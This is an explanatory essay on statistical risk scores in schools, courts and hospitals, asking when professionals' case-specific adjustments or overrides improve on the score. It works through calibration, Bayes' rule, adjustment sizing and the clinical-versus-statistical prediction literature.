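# When people adjust an algorithm's risk score: does case-specific knowledge improve the decision?

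## Risk scores and the reasons people depart from them

A risk score is a number, computed from data on past cases, that estimates how likely an outcome is for a person. Schools use risk scores to find students who may drop out, courts to judge whether a defendant may reoffend, and lenders to estimate whether a borrower will default. In many of these settings, a professional sees the score and then makes the decision. Changing the score, or the risk level drawn from it, before deciding is called an adjustment. Making a decision that departs from what the score or its attached recommendation implies is called an override. Professionals usually justify either one with case-specific information, meaning facts about the person that they know and the algorithm does not use (economists call it private information). Psychologists were already debating in the 1940s whether this kind of knowledge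 improves predictions.

### What a score of 40% means

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system uses more than 40 facts about each student in grades 5 to 8, including race, family income, state test results and school size, to estimate the student's chance of finishing high school on time. It then uses cut-offs to assign each student a risk category. Twice a year, schools receive a list of their students with green, yellow or red beside each name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The department recommends, but does not require, that schools attend to the high-risk students first.

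Other risk scores use different kinds of records. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports that four weeks of clicks and activity logs from an online learning platform are enough to produce usable dropout scores, and that early engagement contributes more to the predictions than students' backgrounds do.

Suppose a student has a dropout score of 40%. In the simplest case, the records hold only her attendance, grades and school, and 200 past students had the same entries. If 80 of them dropped out, her score is 80/200, or 40%. With 40 facts instead of three, hardly any past student matches her exactly, so a real model has to use data from similar students. It still estimates the dropout rate among people with her recorded data.

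There is a precise sense in which that rate is the best available forecast. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorts people into groups with identical recorded data and asks which forecast does best for each group on average. One common yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the student dropped out, 0 if she stayed), where lower is better. If 40% of a group drop out, a forecast of 0.4 for every member earns

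0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24.

A forecast of 0.7 for every member scores 0.33, and any other single number except the group's rate also scores worse than 0.24. Someone who has only the recorded data therefore cannot improve on the group's rate.

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport thought the delinquent was certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that full knowledge of the causes in his life would reveal which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered in 1952 that if every patient were unique in this way, the doctor's own experience with earlier patients would be worthless too. Recht, who retells the exchange, places the psychologist Paul Meehl between the two and nearer to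 Hill. Allport does seem right that the 40% is not a property of the student in the way her height is. No counsellor has full knowledge of the causes either, but a counsellor may know a fact that splits the group. Suppose 100 of the 200 past students had a 70% chance of dropping out and the other 100 had a 10% chance, and nothing in the records distinguished them. The score would be 40% for all 200, and a counsellor who could tell which half this student belongs to would forecast better than the score.

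So the number leaves out whatever nobody recorded, such as a parent's illness, a job offer or a quarrel with a teacher, and whatever happened after the last update. It also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the student:

- The outcome may not be quite the one people have in mind. Wisconsin's system predicts on-time graduation, so a student who needs a fifth year counts the same as one who leaves for good.
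- A different model can give a different number. In a college admissions experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that two models placed 73% of applicants in different tenths of the score range, with most disagreement in the middle of the range.
- Past rates reflect past conditions. If a school taught its earlier students badly and many left, a new student there inherits a high score even if the teaching has improved. Error of this sort, which arises because a score carries forward past treatment, past records or past conditions, is historical-pattern bias.

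Psychologists have older terms for the two ways of reaching a forecast. Statistical prediction combines the facts of a case by a fixed rule or formula. In clinical prediction, a person combines them in their head, whether that person is a doctor, a counsellor or a judge. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that the terms refer to how people combine data, not to where the data come from. If a counsellor rates her impression of a student's motivation from 1 to 5 and enters the rating in a formula, it becomes part of a statistical prediction. A counsellor who looks only at test results but makes up her own mind is predicting clinically, as is one who sees the 40%, talks to the student and settles on 60%.

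### How accurate is a score?

The base rate is the share of a group in which the outcome occurs. About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, so the base rate of not graduating on time is about 10%. With a base rate this low, accuracy (the share of forecasts that turn out right) is a poor guide to how useful the forecasts are. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) makes this point about early-warning models generally. In Wisconsin, a model that predicted on-time graduation for everyone would be right about 90% of the time but would flag none of the students who need help.

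A risk score is calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. If 50 students have a score of 40% and 20 of them drop out, the score is well calibrated at that level; if 35 drop out, it is far too low. People can take the percentage at face value only if the score is calibrated, but a calibrated score is not necessarily useful. A score that gave every student in Wisconsin a 10% risk of late or no graduation would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help a counsellor decide whom to see.

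AUC (short for "area under the curve") measures how well a score ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two students who dropped out had scores of 60% and 30%, and three who stayed had 40%, 20% and 10%. The student who dropped out has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving all five scores would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC at 0.83, so a good AUC does not show that about 40% of the students who score 40% will drop out.

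Two further measures apply once an institution picks a cut-off and flags everyone above it. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the outcome whom the cut-off catches. Precision is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that about 70% of high-risk students graduated on time, against nearly 97% of low-risk students. The high-risk label therefore had a precision of about 30%, which is three times the base rate, so it was informative.

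Moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against precision. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) gives approximate figures for a model that predicts failure in a university computing course where 34.5% of students failed. For every 1,000 students, 345 of whom fail, the figures are roughly as follows.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Precision | Failing students flagged | Passing students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
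| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 279 | 120 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 300 | 209 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 317 | 317 |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.65 to 0.40 finds 38 more failing students and adds about 197 false alarms, or about five for each extra student found. The model can't show whether this is worthwhile, because that depends on what a false alarm leads to. The student may just get a friendly email, or may take a place on a tutoring scheme that another student needed.

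### The broken leg

Meehl's 1954 review of the early studies favoured formulas over clinical judgement, but he also gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. An actuarial table shows that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the table and put the chance of a cinema visit near zero.

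In a broken-leg case, a rare, decisive fact makes the formula's prediction plainly wrong for one person. The fact is too unusual to have a column in the table, and its effect on the outcome is so strong that nobody needs data to estimate it. For the student with the 40% score, a signed contract for a full-time job that starts on Monday might be such a fact. A counsellor's sense that she "seems less committed lately" may well be informative, but it is neither rare nor decisive, and the score may already reflect much of it through her falling attendance.

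Meehl did not think the example gave clinicians a general licence to override the table. People who claim to spot exceptions make many such claims, so someone can count how often they are right. If their record is worse than the table's, he argued, it is sensible to disregard their claims. The closing words of his book, as Recht quotes them, are "always the actuary will have the final word." The example does not settle when case-specific information improves on a score. It does show that a counsellor who says the score is wrong about a student is forecasting a different outcome, and that her forecast can be checked against what happens.

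### Three reasons for an override

Many overrides involve no such claim. Suppose the school offers tutoring to every student with a score above 50%, and a counsellor also offers it to the student with a score of 40%. She may have done so for any of three reasons, which require different tests.

**She predicts a different outcome.** She knows about the job contract and thinks the true chance of dropout is 90%. This is the broken-leg claim or a weaker version of it.

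**The counsellor weighs the errors differently.** She agrees with the school that the student's risk is 40%, but thinks that missing a student who drops out is much worse than tutoring one who would have stayed. If M is the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, and if tutoring prevents the dropout, then it is worth offering when the chance of dropout is above F/(F + M). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, which is the school's rule. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 25%, well below the student's 40%. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that an organisation's budget can also determine the cut-off, which then need not reflect anyone's view of the two errors.

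Judges have aims beyond avoiding two kinds of mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges who received risk scores at sentencing departed from the attached recommendations in systematic ways, "suggestive of alternative objectives." The working paper of the same title reports that judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence is wrong.

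**The counsellor thinks a different action would help.** A risk score estimates what will happen, usually if things go on as they have, but not how much a given action would change that. Tutoring might cut one student's risk from 40% to 20% and another's from 80% to 75%. A counsellor with one tutoring place would then do more good by giving it to the student with the lower score. She might also decide that the student at 80% needs money instead of tutoring.

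Ranking people by risk can give a very different list from ranking them by how much they would benefit from help. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then compared ways of choosing whom to remind if a college could reach only some students. Choosing those least likely to apply, who look the neediest, did very badly. The best policy started with students whose likelihood of applying was in the middle of the range, and by reaching half of all students it would have secured around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminders are a mild intervention and may work mainly on people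 who were already close to acting, so the result does not show that high-risk students gain least from intensive help.

A counsellor claims to forecast better than the score only when she predicts a different outcome, so a study that combines such overrides with those made for other reasons can easily mislead. Suppose counsellors override the 50% rule for 100 students with lower scores, and 30 of those students drop out. If the counsellors were claiming that each student would probably leave, they were wrong in 70 cases. If they thought a miss was three times as bad as a false alarm, a group with a 30% risk was worth tutoring and the overrides were sound. If the tutoring worked, the students' risk beforehand was higher than 30%, and some apparent false alarms were successes. Dawes and colleagues discuss a version of this last problem, in which psychiatric staff predict violence on a ward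 and then take precautions that prevent it. They have little patience for it as a general defence of clinical judgement, because people who use it have to invent a new excuse for each unfavourable study and rarely offer data. That seems a fair reply to excuses made afterwards, but the problem remains for anyone trying to evaluate real overrides.

Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to check whether it was right. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have reoffended if released, so the data contain outcomes only for people whom judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

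The evidence on overrides comes from comparisons of human judgement with formulas, experiments in which people see a score and may depart from it, and records of real decisions in courts, companies and schools. An experimenter can exclude the other two motives by asking participants only for a forecast. Court records usually show the decision but not the motive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, notes that several recent studies find frequent overrides, and that work on isolating judges' reasons for them is only now increasing.

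## What theory says about when an adjustment helps

A counsellor who adjusts a student's risk score is relying on a fact that she thinks changes the odds. Probability theory determines how far that fact should move the forecast, and explains how she can make scores less accurate even when she has real knowledge of her students.

### Updating a score by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it is easiest to use with odds. If a student has a dropout score of 40%, then out of 100 students like her, 40 leave and 60 stay, so her odds of leaving are 2 to 3. Suppose her counsellor learns that she has just taken a part-time job in the school library. If, among students with the same score, such a job is three times as common among those who stay as among those who leave, Bayes' rule multiplies the second number in the odds by three.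 The odds become 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

Counting students gives the same answer. If 10% of the 40 leavers and 30% of the 60 stayers have library jobs, that is 4 leavers and 18 stayers, so the risk for students with a library job is 4 out of 22, or 18%. Among the 78 students without one, 36 leave, so their risk is 46%. A counsellor who lowers the forecast when she finds good news should therefore raise it a little when she looks for the same news and does not find it. If the score is calibrated, her forecasts for all 100 students should average 40%. If her adjustments pull the average well below that, she is too optimistic about some of them.

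The threefold ratio has to hold among students with the same score, and a ratio for the whole school can be badly misleading. Suppose one student in four leaves the school, so the odds of leaving are 1 to 3 for a student we know nothing else about. Failing two courses is six times as common among leavers as among stayers, and good attendance is three times as common among stayers as among leavers. Suppose also that, within each group, failing courses and attendance are unrelated. A student who has failed two courses but attends well then has odds of leaving of 1 × 6 to 3 × 3, or 2 to 3, which gives her a score of 40%.

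Her counsellor sees the 40%, notices that she hardly ever misses a class, and cuts the forecast to 18% by the same arithmetic as before. This time the cut is a mistake because it counts her attendance twice. Her good attendance had already lowered the score from 67% to 40%. Every student with her records attends well, so attendance can't show which of them will leave, and her risk is still 40%.

Much of what counsellors notice falls between the library job and the attendance record. Across the school, an impression that a student is committed may be three times as common among stayers, largely because committed students attend and pass. Among students with the same records, the ratio might be only 1.2. The odds then become 2 to 3.6, and the forecast should fall from 40% to about 36%. A counsellor's experience comes from students with all kinds of records, so she probably has the larger ratio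 in mind.

### How large an adjustment can be

Most counsellors don't calculate odds, so the practical question is whether the adjustments they do make reduce the average squared error, the yardstick behind the Brier score. Let e be the score's error for one student, meaning the outcome (1 for leaving, 0 for staying) minus the score. For a student with a 40% score, e is 0.6 if she leaves and −0.4 if she stays. Let a be the counsellor's adjustment, so that a cut from 40% to 30% is −0.1. After the adjustment the error is e − a, and its square is

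(e − a)² = e² − 2ae + a².

The first term on the right is the squared error of the unadjusted score. On average over many students, then, the adjustments reduce the squared error only if

mean of a·e > ½ × mean of a².

The left side is large when the counsellor raises forecasts for students who go on to leave and lowers them for students who stay. The right side depends only on the size of her adjustments, whether or not they are in the right direction.

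A counsellor might move every 40% score up or down by 10 points. If 43% of the students she moves up leave, and 37% of those she moves down, she is right about which students are at greater risk. But her adjustments fail the condition, because the mean of a·e is 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, which is less than half the mean of a², 0.01 / 2 = 0.005. The mean squared error therefore rises from 0.240 to 0.244.

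She could fix this by making smaller changes. If she multiplies all her adjustments by a factor k, the mean squared error changes by k² × (mean of a²) − 2k × (mean of a·e). This is lowest when

k = (mean of a·e) / (mean of a²),

which for her is 0.3. She should move scores by 3 points instead of 10. Any factor between zero and twice the best one still improves on the raw score, and anything beyond that does harm. So an adjustment in the right direction makes the forecast worse if it is more than twice too large. If a fact truly lowers a group's risk from 40% to 30%, a forecast of 30% gives a mean squared error of 0.21, against 0.22 for the unadjusted score. A forecast of 20% gives 0.22 again, and all the benefit of knowing the fact has gone. At 10% the error is 0.25.

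Inconsistency also makes adjustments less accurate. Part of an adjustment may reflect what the counsellor knows, and part may reflect her mood, the order of her appointments or the last student she saw. Suppose the first part is exactly what her information justifies and the second is random, unrelated to the students' outcomes. By the same algebra, the adjustments then help only if the mean square of the justified part exceeds that of the random part. Justified shifts of 5 points combined with random shifts of 8 points would leave the school worse off than using the score alone. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) suspected that many disagreements between clinicians and formulas, perhaps most, arise because the clinician has weighed the same facts less well and less consistently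 than the formula, rather than because the clinician has noticed something special about the case.

A school that keeps its scores, its counsellors' adjustments and the eventual outcomes can estimate k, but the estimate can be misleading. If the score is 5 points too high for everyone, a counsellor who takes 5 points off every student's score will pass the test without knowing anything about individual students, and the school could get the same gain by recalibrating the score. Averaging over all adjustments can also obscure a few excellent ones among many poor ones.

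### False exceptions

Where an institution only flags people or leaves them alone, a counsellor can accept a flag or override it, but she can't adjust the forecast by, say, 3 points. This makes mistaken overrides more harmful, as a worked example shows.

A school has flagged 1,000 students, of whom 70% will leave. For 20 of them, a fact missing from the records cuts the risk of leaving to 5%. An adviser spots 18 of these 20, but she also mistakes 10% of the other 980 students, or 98, for exceptions. In total, she overrides the flag for 116 students and forecasts that they will stay.

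About 17 of her 18 real exceptions stay. The 980 ordinary students have a risk of about 71%, so about 28 of the 98 false exceptions stay too. She is therefore right about 45 of the 116 students she marked as exceptions, or 39%. If she still finds 18 of the 20 real exceptions, the results at other rates of false exceptions are as follows.

| False-exception rate | Overrides | Share of overrides that are right | Correct forecasts per 1,000 students |
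|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides at all | 0 | n/a | 700 |
| 0% | 18 | 95% | 716 |
| 1% | 28 | 72% | 712 |
| 3.9% | 56 | 50% | 700 |
| 10% | 116 | 39% | 674 |

The adviser breaks even at a false-exception rate of about 3.9%. If she wrongly sees an exception in 10% of ordinary students, the false exceptions outnumber the real ones by more than five to one, because real exceptions are so rare here. She then loses 26 correct forecasts per 1,000 students, even though most people would probably call her a careful judge. With no false exceptions, she could gain only 16.

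These results depend heavily on how many students have decisive hidden facts and how bad each kind of error is. If 100 of the flagged students had such facts instead of 20, an adviser who found 90% of the real exceptions and wrongly saw exceptions in 10% of the other students would be right in about 59% of her overrides. If an override takes away a student's tutoring, and failing to tutor a student who would leave is three times as bad as tutoring one who would stay, then at least 75% of overrides have to be right to break even. With 20 real exceptions, that requires a false-exception rate below about 0.8%, so the adviser in the 1% row would do slightly more harm than good.

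Even at the 10% rate, her opinion contains information. Of the 116 students she picks out, 61% leave, against 71% of the rest. A school that could use her opinion to lower the forecast for those students from 70% to 61% would gain from it, and would still keep them on the list. The harm comes from treating her opinion as a reason to reverse the decision and take them off.

Grove and Meehl used similar arithmetic to infer the quality of overrides from overall results. Where clinician and formula agree, their hit rates are identical, so any difference between them must come from the cases where they disagree. For a yes-or-no outcome, if clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would beat the formula overall. Studies rarely find that they do, so Grove and Meehl concluded that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be wrong. The arithmetic is sound, but it combines all disagreements,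 including those caused by inconsistent weighting. Grove and Meehl conceded that a clinician's deliberate exceptions might be right more often than not without this showing in the overall results, because careless differences outnumber them. In that case, telling clinicians to stop making exceptions would make the results worse. They called this a very important question and knew of no study that had addressed it.

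Meehl's broken leg is a poor model for most exceptions because it relies on two near-certainties. Anyone can see that the leg is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects mobility. A parole board or a dean must often infer both the fact that justifies an exception, such as that someone has "turned a corner", and its effect on the outcome. In the worked case, uncertainty about the fact raises the rate of false exceptions, and uncertainty about its effect means that even a real exception may not bring the risk down to 5%. Grove and Meehl advised that if research showed that deliberate exceptions help, clinicians should be taught to override the formula occasionally and with a high threshold.

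### Telling apart people who look the same to an algorithm

In both double counting and false exceptions, the counsellor acts on things that do not separate the leavers from the stayers among students with the same score. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) generalise this idea in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. In their framework, a person improves on the best feasible algorithm by distinguishing cases that every feasible algorithm treats as alike.

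"Feasible" refers to a class of models that the institution chooses in advance, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Let X be the recorded data, Y the outcome, and f(X) the prediction of a model f from that class. A group of people is indistinguishable if, within the group,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class,

where α is a small tolerance. Cov stands for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and is zero when there is no linear relation between them. In an indistinguishable group, then, no feasible model has more than a trivial ability to say who will have the outcome. The members need not have identical records. Computer scientists have methods for dividing a whole population into groups like this, and call the result a multicalibrated partition.

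To use human judgement, the institution first groups past cases that are indistinguishable from one another. Within each group, it fits a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the expert's forecast alone. For each new case, it then puts the expert's forecast into the regression for that case's group.

In the earlier example, 200 students had identical records and a score of 40%, but half had a 70% chance of dropping out and half had a 10% chance. If a counsellor labels every student "leave" or "stay" and sorts the two halves perfectly, the regression gives a forecast of 10% for "stay" and adds 60 points for "leave", so her confident "leave" becomes a forecast of 70%. The mean squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.15. If her labels were unrelated to the outcomes, the regression would give them a weight of zero and every student's forecast would remain 40%.

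That weight is the covariance between the expert's forecasts and the outcomes, divided by the variance of the forecasts. It serves the same purpose as the best scaling factor above, but the institution calculates it separately for each group, so it can rely on a counsellor for one kind of student and disregard her for another. Alur and colleagues prove that within each group the method's squared error is lower than that of any feasible model by at least four times the squared covariance, minus an allowance of 2α for the tolerance. In the example, the covariance is 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, which equals the fall in error from 0.24 to 0.15.

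For models that give yes-or-no predictions, the framework also provides a test of whether an expert, such as a college's student adviser, knows anything that the models do not. If some model in the class fully accounts for the expert's success in a group, her forecasts add no information about the outcomes once the model's predictions are known. The covariance between her forecasts and the outcomes in that group can then be no larger than √(α/2). If it is clearly larger, no model in the class can fully replace her there.

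An expert may produce a positive result without having extra facts, if she reads the same facts in a way that no model in the class can reproduce. The X-ray study in Alur, Raghavan and Shah's paper appears to be an example, since the radiologists saw only the image. The study compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting collapsed lung tissue in 500 chest X-rays, and overall the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But among the 148 patients whom all eight algorithms classified as having the condition, the radiologists' opinions were informative. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of those who did not have it, while identifying 84.0% of those who did.

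The reported percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. This radiologist therefore cleared 18 patients correctly and 17 wrongly. If his opinion had replaced the algorithms' for this group, the number of correct diagnoses would have risen only from 106 to 107. His opinion is more useful as evidence, because a patient he cleared had about a 49% chance of having the condition, against 72% for the whole group. The comparison calls for some caution because the "true" diagnosis was the majority view of five other radiologists, so a habit that radiologists share would be counted as accuracy.

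Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried the framework on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score calculates each patient's risk from nine recorded facts. They counted a decision to admit as a forecast that the patient would need an urgent procedure, die within 30 days, or come back within 30 days of going home.

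Comparing only patients with identical records would be the most direct way to look for private information, but it leaves too few patients in each group. Even with nine facts, the 2,893 patients in the main sample fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. The study therefore used seven groups that no small decision tree could divide further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. Across all patients, however, adding the decisions to the forecast reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and with 724 patients in the test sample, that difference could easily be due to chance.

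So doctors can have private information and still add little to overall accuracy. The comparison here is a bit unfair to them, because they were not trying to minimise squared error. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of the bad outcomes, and they missed almost nobody who did. One alternative policy let the doctor decide in just one of the seven groups and automated the other 86% of decisions. Among patients who had no bad outcome, the share admitted fell from 77.0% to 53.6%. The policy caught 97.4% of the patients who did have one, which is below the 99% that clinical guidelines require. Whether the policy is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to a missed case.

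Both papers assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome and that the population stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable for reading an X-ray but less so for advising students, because an adviser's forecast is meant to prompt someone to change the outcome.

### Why rules tend to win, and where the argument stops

Recht gives the strongest form of a general argument that a counsellor, however good, should expect to lose to a rule. He points out that Meehl's comparison was limited to questions with a few possible answers, machine-readable facts, and success measured as an average over many cases. Under these conditions, the reasoning that makes a group's rate unbeatable on the Brier score extends to any other scoring method, and the best forecast depends only on that rate and on how the institution scores errors. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people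 have agreed on the measure of success, the measure determines the best decision. He concludes that statistical rules beat intuition almost by definition.

"Almost" matters here because the proof concerns the best possible rule, which uses rates that nobody knows until all the outcomes are in. A real model must estimate those rates from past cases. Recht acknowledges that the model may have too few facts or too many, and that missing data are a persistent problem. A counsellor may therefore well beat the model her school bought, even if she cannot beat the best possible rule.

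If the counsellor has a fact that the rule lacks, the argument no longer applies to her as it stands. The obvious remedy is to add the fact to the rule. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding whatever clinicians think matters, even an overall impression of the person, and testing whether it improves the model. They prefer this to having clinicians overrule the model. It works for facts that recur, but less well for a decisive oddity that turns up once in several thousand cases, because there are too few past cases to learn from. Grove and Meehl note that many different oddities, each very rare, could together affect a sizable share of people. A school could still record the counsellor's judgement that a student is an exception, whatever the reason, and use the data to estimate how much weight that judgement deserves.

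The future may also stop resembling the past. According to Recht, prediction rules lose accuracy quickly if nobody maintains them, and medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they go out of date within years. Suppose a college abolishes its fees. Risk scores built on earlier students will now be too high, and an adviser who lowers them may improve every forecast she makes. But she is using knowledge about the college, not about any one student. The sensible response is to correct the score for everyone, since advisers who correct it one student at a time will do so unevenly. In a completely new situation, Recht thinks both the clinician and the rule are stuck.

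The argument for rules is least useful for open-ended questions. A score can estimate how likely a student is to leave, but it can't show what is going wrong for her or what could be done about it. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for those questions. A counsellor who chooses an unusual plan after a long conversation isn't overriding a forecast, so the fact that rules forecast better than people is no reason to distrust the plan. But any claim that the plan will probably work is a forecast, which someone can check against the results of similar plans.

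The last condition is that success is measured on average. Recht objects that people care more about what a decision does to them than about its effect on the average, and he worries about removing discretion from doctors and judges, who often consider benefits that no statistic captures. This objection carries weight as a point about what institutions owe people, but it gives much less support to the idea that case-by-case forecasts are more accurate. If a counsellor's forecasts are less accurate on average than the score, a student who knows nothing else about her own case should expect the counsellor's forecast for her to be less accurate too.

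Allport made the more radical objection that we can learn nothing about an individual from a frequency in a group, because the individual will either reoffend or not. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a patient whose doctor recommends a dangerous operation. The patient asks how often it works and how many people die during it, and the doctor replies that statistics are beside the point because every patient is unique. Grove and Meehl think that nobody should be satisfied with this reply, since the doctor can't say in advance whether this patient will be among the successes, and the rates are the best guide available. In their second example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. It obviously matters which gun he picks, even though he will play only once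 and there is no series of trials to average over. Dawes and colleagues add that if statistics did not apply to individuals, testing the Salk polio vaccine on groups of people in 1954 would have been pointless.

These replies seem to refute the claim that frequencies are irrelevant to a single case, but they don't show which frequency to use. Grove and Meehl call this a real problem and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. An actuary would start from the death rate for white men of 75. The rate rises if the group is limited to men with Meehl's heart-valve damage, falls if it is limited further to those who walk five miles a day and have given up smoking, and rises again if they must also have another heart condition. Each figure is a correct rate for a group he belongs to. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest group that is still large enough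 to give a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree, and groups shrink quickly because even ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations.

A counsellor who adjusts a student's score because of something she knows is placing the student in a narrower group, such as students with a 40% score and a new job in the library. Usually nobody has counted how many students in that group leave, so she is estimating a rate that the records don't contain. She may have made hundreds of these estimates over the years, enough for someone to count the outcomes across all of them.

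## Comparisons of human judgement with formulas

Researchers have been comparing people's predictions with those of formulas since the 1920s. In the usual design, a person and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people, and the researcher checks both sets of predictions against what happened.

In 1943 the psychologist Sarbin compared how well college counsellors and a regression equation predicted new students' grades. A regression equation multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This one used only a college aptitude test and the high-school record. According to Grove and Meehl, the counsellors had both of these, along with an earlier interviewer's notes, further tests, personality and vocational-interest questionnaires, and an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies, siblings and whether the student had a quiet place to study. Each counsellor then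 interviewed the student before classes began.

The counsellors predicted grades about as well as the equation for women, but less well for men. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) lists the correlations between predicted and actual grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For women, the correlation was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. For men, it was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in grades that the predictions account for, which for men was 20% for the equation and 12% for the counsellors. If the interviews revealed anything useful about the men, the counsellors gained less accuracy from it than they lost in how they weighed the facts.

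Meehl's 1954 review covered about 20 comparisons, and clinicians did not clearly win any of them. Meehl scored one study in their favour, but its test statistics were inflated, and Grove and Meehl later counted it as a tie. The oldest comparison was a 1928 study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age, type of crime and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

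In a 1941 study by Wittman, the formula consisted largely of clinical impressions. She combined 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia, some of them highly interpretive, to predict how well each patient would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff also judged the outcomes, which probably made their own predictions look more accurate. Evidently the kinds of observations they made were useful for prediction, but they combined them poorly.

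### The meta-analyses

Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons. Grove searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that compared human predictions of health or behaviour with mechanical ones, and found 136, containing 617 comparisons. The outcomes ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies, and the people predicting them ranged from complete novices to medical specialists. Grove and Meehl summarised the meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) in 1996, and Grove and four colleagues published it in full in 2000.

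For each study, Grove took the median difference in accuracy between clinicians and formula and converted it to a common scale. He counted differences smaller than 0.1 on that scale as roughly equal; 0.1 is the gap between 50% and 60% correct, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64.

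Formulas clearly beat people in a little under half of the studies. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That is reasonable if an institution only wants a forecast, but in those ties people were about as accurate as the formula.

The eight exceptions had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common. This disappointed Grove and Meehl, who had hoped to find areas where clinicians could specialise. They attribute the exceptions to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. Neither experience nor years of training made much difference to how well people did compared with the formula. Formulas that weighted the facts did better than plain sums but, excluding one unusually large study, formulas that allowed facts to interact gained only about two percentage points over simpler ones.

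Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at mental health practitioners. They analysed 92 effect sizes from 67 studies, spanning 56 years of research, and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall than practitioners' judgement. In the most stringent set of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the gain in accuracy was 13%. The gain varied with the type of prediction, the type of formula, the setting, and how much information was available.

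Kuncel and colleagues analysed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. The judges knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. The average correlations with later outcomes were as follows:

| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
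| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring 30% of its applicants loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system if people combine the information in their heads instead of using a formula. The gaps for some other outcomes are less certain. Testing a formula on the people whose data were used to set its weights overstates its accuracy. Under the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though they did not do worse than human judgement on any of them.

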